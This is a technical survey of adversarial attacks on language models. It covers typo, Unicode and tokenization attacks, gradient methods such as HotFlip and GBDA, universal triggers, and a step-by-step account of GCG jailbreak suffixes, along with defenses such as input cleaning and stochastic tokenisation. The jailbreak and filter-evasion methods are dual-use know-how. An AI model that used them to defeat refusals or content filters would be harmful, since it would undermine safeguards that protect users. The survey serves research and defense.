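Readers can usually recognize a misspelled word, such as "riigs" for "rings". Attacks on spelling therefore avoid most of the dispute over whether the altered text keeps its meaning, though many of the changes are visible.

Character changes work on Transformers because of the tokenizer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. The tokenizer keeps "boston" as a single token because the word is in its vocabulary, but it splits the misspelling "bosfon", which is not in the vocabulary, into "bo", "##sf" and "##on", where ## marks a piece that continues a word.

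The model has one embedding for "boston", which it learned from mentions of the city in its training text. The typo replaces this with three embeddings that the model learned mostly from other words, and the lookup ignores the fact that the two spellings share five of their six letters. Later layers can recover some of the meaning from the context, and training on text that contains real typos improves their ability to do so. Many typos are therefore harmless, and an attacker searches for the harmful ones.

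### Typing errors

DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), scores words by their effect on the classifier's output and then makes small edits to the top-scoring ones, such as swapping two letters or deleting one. Gao and colleagues report that the attack, which predates BERT, lowered accuracy by an average of 68% on a word-level recurrent network and 48% on a character-level convolutional network. The character-level network probably lost less accuracy because a typo changes only one or two of its inputs, while the word-level network receives an unknown word in place of the original.

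A white-box attacker can't compute a Transformer's gradient for a letter, because the model receives tokens rather than letters. Liu and colleagues instead replace pieces of words. Their attack finds the words with the largest gradients and splits each into the longest vocabulary piece that fits at the start, the longest that fits at the end, and whatever lies between. It then uses gradients to search for a new middle piece that favours a wrong label, penalising pieces that look different or change the word's length. In one Yelp review, changing "rock" to "robk", "rings" to "riigs", "baby" to "bacy" and "stating" to "staging" switched the classifier's label from positive to negative.

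The attacker still has to submit text, and the tokenizer splits the altered words again. For 31.2% of the words, this produced different tokens from those the search had chosen, but only about 3% of the attacks failed as a result.

The table gives BERT's accuracy under several attacks, as Liu and colleagues report it. The last column counts the characters changed per news story.

| Attack | What it changes | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | Characters changed, AG News |
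|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% | – |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 23.7% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 23.4 |
| White-box subword attack | Characters | 3.2% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 17.3 |
| TextFooler | Words | 12.6% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 97.5 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 10.6% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 83.4 |
| BAE | Words | 13.0% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 65.2 |

The white-box attack does more damage than any of the word attacks and DeepWordBug does less, though both change far fewer characters. The comparison is less reliable because the word attacks and the character attacks probably ran on different copies of BERT. The accuracies for TextFooler and BERT-Attack on Yelp and IMDB are identical to those Li and colleagues had published two years earlier, for classifiers with slightly lower original accuracy.

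Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, tested BERT-Attack and an attack that imitates typing errors on the same five Transformer classifiers of film reviews. BERT-Attack fooled BERT on 100% of the reviews, and the typing errors fooled it on 50%. The typing errors affected about half as many words (1.58 per review against 3.09) but took almost three times as many queries to find (381 against 135). On XLNet, the success rates were 100% and 90%. Every rate they report is a multiple of ten, which suggests that they attacked about ten reviews per model, so a gap of ten points may be a single review. In one example, changing only "without" to "wlthout" switched a classifier's answer from positive, with 83% confidence, to negative, with 74%.

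People notice most of these edits when they look for them. Liu and colleagues asked three judges to find and correct the altered words in 100 texts from each of several datasets. The judges found more than 92% of the words and restored between 82% and 93%. They also labelled the altered texts less accurately. On Yelp, their accuracy fell from 91.2% to 82.2%, a much smaller drop than BERT's, which was from 97.3% to 4.0%.

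### Digits and symbols in place of letters

People who want to evade a content filter often write "0ffensive" or "f-a-k-e" without using a search algorithm. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2024), in *Camouflage Is All You Need*, automated this against models that detect offensive tweets or Covid-19 misinformation. Their software picks out the important words in a text and disguises them with look-alike symbols, extra punctuation or reordered syllables.

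With simple substitutions in 15% of the words, BERT's score fell by 2% on offensive tweets and 4% on misinformation. With every technique applied to 65% of the words, it fell by 14% and 21%. The largest losses for Pythia, a generative model, were 16% on both tasks, and mBART, a translation model, lost up to 26% on misinformation. These losses are much smaller than DeepWordBug's, probably because the software chooses its disguises without querying the classifier. Many readers would also struggle to read the strongest disguises. "ARREST3D" is easy to read, but the heaviest setting turns some words into strings of symbols with almost no letters.

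### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's scripts a number, lets an attacker change a text without changing its appearance. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four kinds of edit. The table applies each to the word "good", using control characters listed in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024).

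| Edit | What the attacker writes | What the model's tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | A Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin "o" | A letter from another alphabet |
| Invisible | Character U+200C, which has no visible shape, between two letters | An extra character inside the word |
| Reordering | Character U+202E, which displays text from right to left, followed by "doog" | The letters in reverse order |
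| Deletion | "gox", a backspace character (U+0008), then "od" | An extra letter and a backspace |

In each case the reader sees "good", provided that the software displaying the text obeys the control characters, but the tokenizer works from the underlying characters. As *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains, the tokenizer has no entry for the altered word, so it produces either an "unknown" token or the wrong pieces. The study used such edits to hide evidence from automated fact-checkers. Its black-box search tried different positions and characters and kept those that most lowered the score of the correct answer. It often chose names and main verbs, which are the most important words for fact-checking.

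Boucher and colleagues found that three such edits were enough to make most models useless, and that the attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control the results for particular queries on Google and Bing. Criminals used invisible characters before these researchers did. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which identifies 24 usable invisible characters, cites a 2018 phishing campaign that put such characters inside malicious links to get past the filters of Microsoft's Office 365.

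Companies may have fixed these particular systems since, but the characters still get through, at least in text messages. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested altered messages over both SMS and its successor, RCS. The look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

### The same text, divided differently

An attacker can also keep every character the same and change only where the text is divided into tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The pieces "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary and spell the same word, but the tokenizer never produces that division because it merges characters into pieces by fixed rules in a fixed order. Researchers call the tokenizer's own output the canonical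 tokenization and every other division non-canonical.

The number of ways to divide a sentence into tokens grows exponentially with its length. Even a single word can have several divisions. Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" can then be one token, or it can be split so that "re", "ol" and "ution" are each either kept whole or spelled out in letters, which makes 1 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 9 divisions.

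Models handle unfamiliar divisions surprisingly well. Geh and colleagues gave three small models 15 multiple-choice questions, each divided at random in many ways, and accuracy fell gradually as the divisions moved further from the canonical one. A targeted search does more damage than random division. It starts from one division, checks every division a small edit away, keeps the one that makes the attacker's chosen output most probable, and repeats. Geh and colleagues found that such divisions can also weaken a model's refusals. They attribute this to safety training that uses comparatively little text, all of it divided canonically. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) examines the same weakness in models that developers have edited to change or remove particular facts.

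Few people can mount this attack on somebody else's system, because the attacker has to submit token IDs instead of text and the search needs the model's probabilities. Most commercial services take text and tokenise it themselves, so users can't choose how it is divided. Anyone who runs an open model can submit token IDs and read the probabilities, but they can also retrain the model, so the attack adds little to what they can already do.

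A service that does accept token numbers can convert them back to text and tokenise the text again, but this may replace a legitimate token with a different one that stands for the same text. Gemma 2, for instance, has 8,381 pairs of tokens that stand for the same text, including a pair for the letter "q". Retokenising also does not protect against typos and invisible characters, because these change the text itself. An attacker who can only send text uses such edits to control the tokens.

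### Training on random divisions

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from non-canonical divisions and tested a possible remedy. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on word puzzles, such as which of four words contains the most b's. It got 94.0% right with canonical tokens, but 64.2% when they divided the questions into tokens at random.

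They then searched for the worst divisions with a version of Geh and colleagues' method. For a division u of the question, with correct answer a_y and wrong answers a_c, the search maximises

max_{c≠y} P(a_c | u) − P(a_y | u)

which is the lead of the most probable wrong answer over the right one. Accuracy dropped to 6.1%, well below the 25% that guessing would achieve, though every question still contained exactly the same text.

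Puzzles about letters are an extreme case. A larger Llama model, with eight billion parameters and ten solved examples in its prompt, lost 6.8 points on school science questions and only 1.9 on questions about everyday physics when its input was divided into tokens at random.

The remedy is stochastic tokenisation, which splits the training text into tokens at random so that the model sees each word divided in many ways. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 puzzles, each divided in ten random ways. The best method, which chooses with equal probability among all divisions with a set number of extra cuts, raised accuracy under the targeted search from 6.1% to 69.6%. The test was fair because the search ran against the retrained model itself, but the search tried only small changes at each step. Accuracy on canonical questions stayed between 93.8% and 96.2%, and the method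 adds no computation when the model is in use.

Doing the same in pre-training made the model worse on canonical text. Steger and colleagues trained a model of 50 million parameters from scratch. Its perplexity on canonical text, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Part of the rise is unsurprising, since the model had also learned to give some probability to non-canonical tokens. But accuracy on canonical science questions also fell, from 37.8% to 33.0%. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because developers can randomise the question and keep the answer canonical.

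The training may help with ordinary typos. The small model's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with keyboard errors, but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with contractions. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 41 questions, so neither change is strong evidence.

### Cleaning the text first

Another approach is to repair the text before it reaches the tokenizer. A spelling corrector that turns "bosfon" back into "boston" restores the original token without changing the model. In the altered Yelp review, however, "bacy" is one letter away from "baby", but also from "lacy" and "racy", so a corrector may choose the wrong word. "Staging", also from that review, is correctly spelled, so a corrector that only looks words up in a dictionary won't change it. A corrector that uses context can do better, but may also change slang and unusual names that were already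 right. An attacker who can query the whole system can search for errors that the corrector repairs wrongly.

For invisible edits, Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the input, as conventional software does. Unicode's normalisation rules do part of this by converting variants such as full-width letters to the ordinary ones, but they don't change a Cyrillic "о" because it is a different letter from the Latin "o". Catching it requires a list of look-alikes, which the Unicode Consortium publishes.

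Applying that list to all text would garble genuine Russian. A filter could apply it only to words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss "сор", which is entirely Cyrillic and looks just like the English word "cop". Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. U+200C keeps apart letters that would otherwise join, and U+202E exists for scripts that run from right to left. A service that handles only English can delete them all, but a multilingual service that did so would damage some of its users' text. Digits cause trouble in any language, because a rule that turns "0ffensive" into "offensive" also turns "100" into "1oo".

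*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tested rules for recovering the original letters alongside two changes to the model: training on altered text, and using embeddings based on each character's appearance. These visual embeddings give a look-alike nearly the same vector as the letter it imitates. They suit a model that reads individual characters, but most Transformers look up vectors for pieces of words. A defender could instead turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, which would discard anything invisible. This defense depends on the recognition software being trustworthy, and *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor that makes such software add invisible characters to its output.

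## Choosing tokens by gradient

Liu and colleagues used BERT's gradients to pick word pieces for a replacement attack, which did more damage than any other attack they compared. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, but swapping tokens replaces the whole embedding, which may have a quite different effect.

### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient anyway and treat the jump as if it were a small step. Let L be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and let e_v be the embedding of token v. Keep the rest of the text fixed, so that L depends only on the vector at position i, where the current token is x_i. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with the flat one that touches it at the current point, gives

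L(e_v) ≈ L(e_{x_i}) + (e_v − e_{x_i}) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at e_{x_i}. Replacing x_i with v therefore changes the loss by about (e_v − e_{x_i}) · ∇L. The vector for the position is the same before and after, so it cancels out.

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive this estimate from one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary item, with 1 for the item present and 0 for all others. Replacing a with b subtracts 1 from entry a and adds 1 to entry b, so the estimated change is ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a. The embedding lookup multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, so ∂L/∂x_b equals e_b · ∇L and the two formulas agree.

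One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every position. Scoring a candidate then takes a single dot product. *CamoDocs* (2026), which applies the method to retrieved documents, notes that e_{x_i} · ∇L is the same for every candidate at a position, so the attacker can rank candidates by e_v · ∇L alone.

For a worked example, suppose that embeddings have two numbers and a classifier correctly labels "a dull film" negative. "Dull" has the embedding (1, 0). As the vector (p, q) at that position varies, the loss is L = 4p − p² + q, so the gradient is (4 − 2p, 1), which at "dull" equals (2, 1). The loss at "dull" is 3. (All of this is invented.)

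| Candidate | Embedding | Jump from "dull" | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 4.75 − 3 = 1.75 |
| quiet | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| awful | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The estimate ranks "quiet" first, but switching to "quiet" doesn't change the loss, and the best choice is "slow". Between "dull" and "quiet", the loss rises to 4 at p = 2 and then falls back, and the gradient at "dull" contains no information about that peak. The estimate is close for the short jump to "slow". An attacker who ran the model on the two top-ranked candidates would have found that "slow" was the better choice.

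Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the gradient estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a generative model. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, which is the same search problem although the goal is not to attack the model. Among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, those that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the largest improvements clustered near the top. The estimate also gave poor ranks to many tokens that would have helped, most of them punctuation and formatting.

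### HotFlip's own results

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models other than Transformers, mainly a news classifier that reads single characters through convolutional and recurrent layers. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto moved the classifier's prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. To combine several changes, they kept the ten most promising altered texts at each step and recomputed the gradients for each. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. The changes hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

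The method nearly failed when it replaced whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. Under those rules they fooled a convolutional sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This supports the explanation given earlier for HotFlip's weak showing in Morris and colleagues' comparison, where similar rules applied. Ranking the whole vocabulary by gradient is little help if the rules then exclude almost all of it.

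Later work still uses the formula. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to swap tokens in a model's output so that a rival model trained on that output learns less.

### One trigger for many inputs

An attacker who gives up on preserving the text can use the full vocabulary. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short token sequence that produces a chosen output when placed in front of any input. They search for the trigger t_adv that minimises

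E_t [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

which is the average over inputs t of the model's loss on the attacker's label ỹ. HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label, whereas this search lowers the loss on a wrong one.

The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and attaches it to a batch of inputs. It averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch and uses HotFlip's formula to list the most promising replacement tokens. It then works through the positions from left to right, measures the actual loss for the listed tokens, keeps the best few sequences and repeats with new batches. This computationally heavy search runs only once, and anyone can then paste the trigger into an input without access to the model.

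| Task | Model attacked | Transformer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Recurrent network | No | Three words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | ESIM and DA | No | "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89.5% to 0.03% (ESIM) and 0.15% (DA) |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | BiDAF | No | The model answered "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions |
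| Text generation | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Yes | 63 of 100 outputs contained explicit racism |

Wallace and colleagues found the sentiment trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". They excluded sentiment words from the search because it could otherwise have returned a word like "awful". Lengthening the trigger from one word to ten lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 46% to 13%.

Putting "championship" in front of the hypotheses left accuracy on entailment pairs below 1% on all three models tested, almost as low as "nobody" did. "Nobody" arguably negates a hypothesis, which could make the changed prediction correct, but "championship" doesn't. Both triggers work because some words in the hypotheses of SNLI, the training data, occur mostly with one label. "Nobody" has the strongest association with contradiction. Without a search, Wallace and colleagues cut the DA model's accuracy on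 entailment pairs to 2.26% by using "no", another word associated with contradiction. Accuracy on pairs labelled contradiction fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't add shared words to every pair.

For question answering, the trigger goes in front of the paragraph and contains the attacker's chosen answer. Its success depends mostly on the tokens around that answer. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the other tokens, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. When they cut every question to the single word "where", the "new york" trigger succeeded every time. BiDAF apparently selected text that resembled a place in a suitable context, and the rest of the question had little effect on its answer.

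The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues reached that rate on a version of BiDAF with different embeddings, after adapting the trigger to that model by querying it while deleting trigger tokens. The original trigger had a success rate of 31.6% on BiDAF, the model it was built on, and 49.7% on the version with different embeddings. On QANet, the closest of these models to a Transformer because it combines convolutions with self-attention, the triggers built on BiDAF alone succeeded on only 9% to 22% of questions.

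GPT-2 is the only full Transformer among the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked. No single continuation suits every prompt, so they tried to elicit racist content in general. They wrote thirty racist statements and optimised a six-token trigger to make those statements more probable. The resulting nonsense sequence also worked on the version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, where 58% of outputs were explicitly racist. The trigger includes a word for an ethnic group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of outputs. GPT-2 had no safety training, so this result doesn't show whether the attack would work on models that have learned to refuse.

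Most of these triggers are gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can easily detect them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) generates triggers that read naturally and are therefore harder to detect.

### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

HotFlip uses the gradient at one token to estimate the effect of replacing it with another, but that estimate may not hold at the new token. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that chooses specific tokens only at the end. Until then, it gives every position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities, which can change by small amounts.

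The probabilities come from a matrix Θ with one row per position and one column per token. The softmax of row i gives the probabilities π_i, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

e(π_i) = Σ_j (π_i)_j · e_j

In the two-dimensional example, a mix of 70% "dull", 20% "slow" and 10% "quiet" has the embedding 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (1.5, 1) + 0.1 × (3, 0) = (1.3, 0.2). No token has that embedding, but the model can process it and return a gradient.

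The danger is that the optimiser settles on a blend that fools the model although no actual token would. GBDA therefore feeds in random samples that are nearly pure tokens. It draws a noise value g_ij from the Gumbel distribution for each entry and computes

(π̃_i)_j = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

Taking the token with the largest Θ_ij + g_ij would give an exact sample from π_i. The softmax approximates this choice with a function that is smooth in Θ, so gradients can pass through it. The lower the temperature T, the closer the softmax comes to putting all the weight on one token.

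The quantity to minimise has three parts:

E[ℓ(e(π̃), y)] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · ρ(x, π̃)

The first term, ℓ, falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, so it penalises text that reads badly. The last term, ρ, penalises changes in meaning. It matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that a language model computes from context, and equals 1 minus the weighted average similarity. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

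Guo and colleagues start each original token at 12 or 15 in Θ and all other entries at 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. After 100 steps, they draw up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stop at the first one the model gets wrong.

This attack was tested on the Transformers GPT-2, BERT and XLM, a multilingual model. On AG News, it cut GPT-2's accuracy from 94.8% to 6.6% and XLM's from 94.4% to 5.4%. On MNLI, a larger entailment dataset, the three models' accuracy after the attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%. The table gives results for BERT.

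| Dataset | BERT, unaltered text | GBDA on BERT | GBDA built on GPT-2, tried on BERT | Queries to BERT | BERT-Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 107 | 10.6% | 213 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 43 | 5.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 116 | 11.4% | 454 |

The fourth column shows transfer by sampling. The attacker optimises Θ on a GPT-2 classifier, draws up to 1,000 texts and submits them to BERT one at a time until BERT misclassifies one. This attack needs only BERT's predicted label, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack need its confidence. Texts drawn from the same matrices reduced the accuracy of three other Transformers, ALBERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, to between 12% and 17% on IMDB.

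The transfer attack beat the direct attack on Yelp, probably because it had ten times as many tries and changed the text more (average similarity to the original was 0.83, against 0.92 for the direct attack). The attacker also had a considerable advantage because the GPT-2 classifier had been fine-tuned for the same task. The comparison with BERT-Attack is also weaker than it looks, because BERT-Attack's Yelp and IMDB figures again match those published by Li and colleagues, which probably came from a different copy of BERT.

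Guo and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder and reported no human ratings. Their examples suggest that the encoder missed some changes in meaning. In one entailment pair, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official criteria, and the hypothesis says that "no assigned value" for the maximum exists. GBDA changes "no" to "varying", and the model's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. This counts as a successful attack, though entailment may well be the right answer for the new sentence. In a news story, GBDA changes "accession talks with Turkey" to "accession talks with Barcelona".

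GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. For a 200-token review and a 30,000-token vocabulary, Θ needs six million entries. Retokenising the adversarial text can also produce different tokens from those GBDA selected. For example, "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". This affects only about 2% of tokens, and the accuracies above already account for it.

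### Gradient-chosen against random tokens

Random token replacements also harm a model, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show what the gradient contributed. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-guided replacements with random ones in 300 passages of Wikipedia text. They picked 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position, a HotFlip-style attack listed the 50 tokens with the highest estimated loss, ran GPT-2 with each, and kept whichever raised the actual loss most, or the original token if none raised it. The control texts had a random vocabulary token at every position the attack changed.

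The loss here is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which was 3.92 for GPT-2 on the clean passages.

| GPT-2 (smallest version) | Gradient-chosen tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, 5% of positions | 5.38 | 4.81 |
| Loss, 30% of positions | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| Change in generated text, 5% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Change in generated text, 30% | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The last two rows give the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the texts that GPT-2 generated from the clean and the altered passage. The chosen tokens raised the loss above the clean baseline by about one and a half times as much as random ones did. A model that gave each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so at 30% GPT-2 did worse than uniform guessing. However, the average appears to include the inserted tokens themselves, and some of the increase must come from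 how improbable they are in context. The chosen tokens also raised the loss more than random ones in three larger versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, by 0.53 to 0.65 at the lower rate and 1.19 to 2.33 at the higher.

The comparison with the control overstates the gradient's contribution, because the attack kept the best of 50 tokens it had tried, while the control drew only one. The best of 50 random tokens would have been a fairer control. When Chan and colleagues shortened the list to one token, so that the gradient alone determined the choice, the loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 tokens on the list, it was 11.65. The single-token figure isn't strictly comparable, since an attack with one candidate probably leaves more positions unchanged. Still, most of the advantage appeared only when the attack could test several candidates on the model.

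At the 30% rate, Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's vectors for the clean and altered passages after each layer, leaving out the embeddings, where a difference is inevitable. The chosen tokens made the altered passages' vectors less similar to the clean ones than random tokens did, in addition to doing more damage to the output. They also caused a larger rise in the estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary.

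A further test suggests, though only for random tokens, that altered text raises the loss partly through attention heads that tend to copy, meaning that they make the token they attend to more probable as output. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, each of which performs its own version of the attention calculation. Chan and colleagues ran the altered text, restored one head's output to its value on the clean text, and measured how much of the increase in loss this undid. Restoration helped most with heads that tend to copy, with a correlation of 0.73 after allowing for the head's layer and the size of its weights. This makes sense because such a head would pass a wrong token on to later positions, but the correlation does not prove that copying is the cause.

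### What access to the weights gains

Gradients let an attacker consider many more candidate tokens. Trying all 30,000 tokens at each position of a 20-token text takes 600,000 runs of the model, while HotFlip estimates the effect of every substitution with one forward and one backward pass. But TextFooler, which tries only synonyms, needs at most about 1,000 runs for a text of that length. The gradient therefore saves the most computation when any token is allowed, as in a universal trigger, and the least when the text has to keep its meaning.

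*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of attack on short film reviews. The table gives their success rates against an ordinary BERT and one also trained on TextFooler's examples.

| Attack | Access | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained against TextFooler | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Queries | 82.8% | 43.6% | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | Queries | 86.4% | 76.4% | 1.69 |
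| BAE | Queries | 86.6% | 77.5% | 1.15 |
| GBDA | Gradients | 85.7% | 79.7% | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 93.5% | 81.8% | 3.65 |

On the ordinary model, GBDA did slightly better than TextFooler and slightly worse than BERT-Attack and BAE, but took about seven to eleven times as long as these three. On the hardened model, it beat BAE, the best of the three, by two points. TextGrad, Hou and colleagues' own method, takes candidates from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does, and uses gradients to choose positions and replacements together. It beat the best query-only attack by seven points, which is probably a fair measure of what gradients add under such rules, though developers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

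Gradient search also gets stuck when an early choice leads to a prompt that no single replacement improves. This is why Cardoso and colleagues often got widely different results when they ran the same search several times from the same starting prompt. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that GBDA and a stronger attack called ARCA mostly failed on harder tasks with generative models, where a few tokens had to control the output from a distance. ARCA found no working prompt in nearly 90% of the cases, and still failed in most of them with ten times as many tokens. GCG, a later attack on generative models, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then chooses among them by their exact loss. The gradient therefore does not have to be exact, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out.

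## Optimised token sequences against generative models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix, a short run of tokens that the attacker adds after a prompt. GCG often succeeds where GBDA and ARCA failed.

### The objective

The attacker chooses a target text with tokens t_1 to t_n and looks for the suffix x that minimises

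L(x) = −Σ_i log p(t_i | prompt, x, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

This token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so it falls as the target becomes more probable. As an invented example, suppose the target is "bananas are blue", each word is one token, and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.4 and 0.02. The loss is −ln(0.001 × 0.4 × 0.02) = 11.7. A swap in the suffix that raises the first probability to 0.01 lowers the loss to 9.4. A swap that instead raises the third to 0.1 lowers the loss only to 10.1, despite the larger absolute increase in probability, because the loss depends on proportional changes.

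For a jailbreak, Zou and colleagues use a target phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, because a model that starts this way usually goes on to answer. They don't target the harmful answer itself, since there are many possible answers and each fits only one request. Targeting only the word "Sure" is riskier, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

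### GCG step by step

The search can start from 20 exclamation marks. With "bananas are blue" as the target, each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every suffix position.
2. For each position, list the 256 tokens that HotFlip's first-order estimate ranks best. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from these lists.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute the exact loss on "bananas are blue".
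5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues run 500 rounds with 512 candidates each, so choosing about 20 tokens takes 256,000 evaluations. GCG takes the best candidate in each round even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in picking one position per round and testing swaps only there. This restriction makes it much less effective. In a test with 100 harmful target strings, GCG made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, print the exact string 88% of the time and Llama-2-7B-Chat 57% of the time. AutoPrompt's rates were 25% and 3%, and GBDA never succeeded.

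GCG finds one suffix for many requests by adding up the losses for several requests and bringing in a new one only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues built one suffix per model from 25 requests. On 100 new requests, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. Surprisingly, suffixes tailored to a single request had succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama-2. The 84% comes from a single suffix, so luck may explain some of the difference.

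### What later methods change

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, GCG included, and sorts them into three types.

Twenty-one methods are coordinate searches, which build the suffix from actual tokens, usually by swapping them as GCG does. MAC averages the gradient over successive rounds. DeGCG, from *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), optimises for the target's first token before the rest, because the first token is the hardest to force in a jailbreak. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient, though forward passes take most of the computation in GCG. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes tokens that contribute little. On average, it could remove only 4.1% of a 20-token GCG suffix, less than one token, so nearly every token seems to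 matter.

Eight methods are continuous relaxations, which optimise a blend of tokens at each position, as GBDA does. ADC starts with blends of many tokens and gradually concentrates each blend on a single token. The remaining four are gradient-free. PRS makes random changes and keeps those that lower the loss, and LLS is a genetic algorithm. These need the model's probabilities but not its weights.

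*Claudini* gives every method the same compute budget of 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each method must find a 15-token suffix that, with no other prompt, makes the model output a target of ten random tokens. The table shows the loss on targets that nobody had used to develop or tune the methods. "Tuned" means that Optuna, a standard program, searched for better settings on Qwen.

| Method | Type | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
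|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, best version | Coordinate | 4.05 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack | Coordinate | 5.16 | 3.84 | 3.26 |
| GCG | Coordinate | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| PGD | Continuous | 7.12 | 3.54 | 4.44 |
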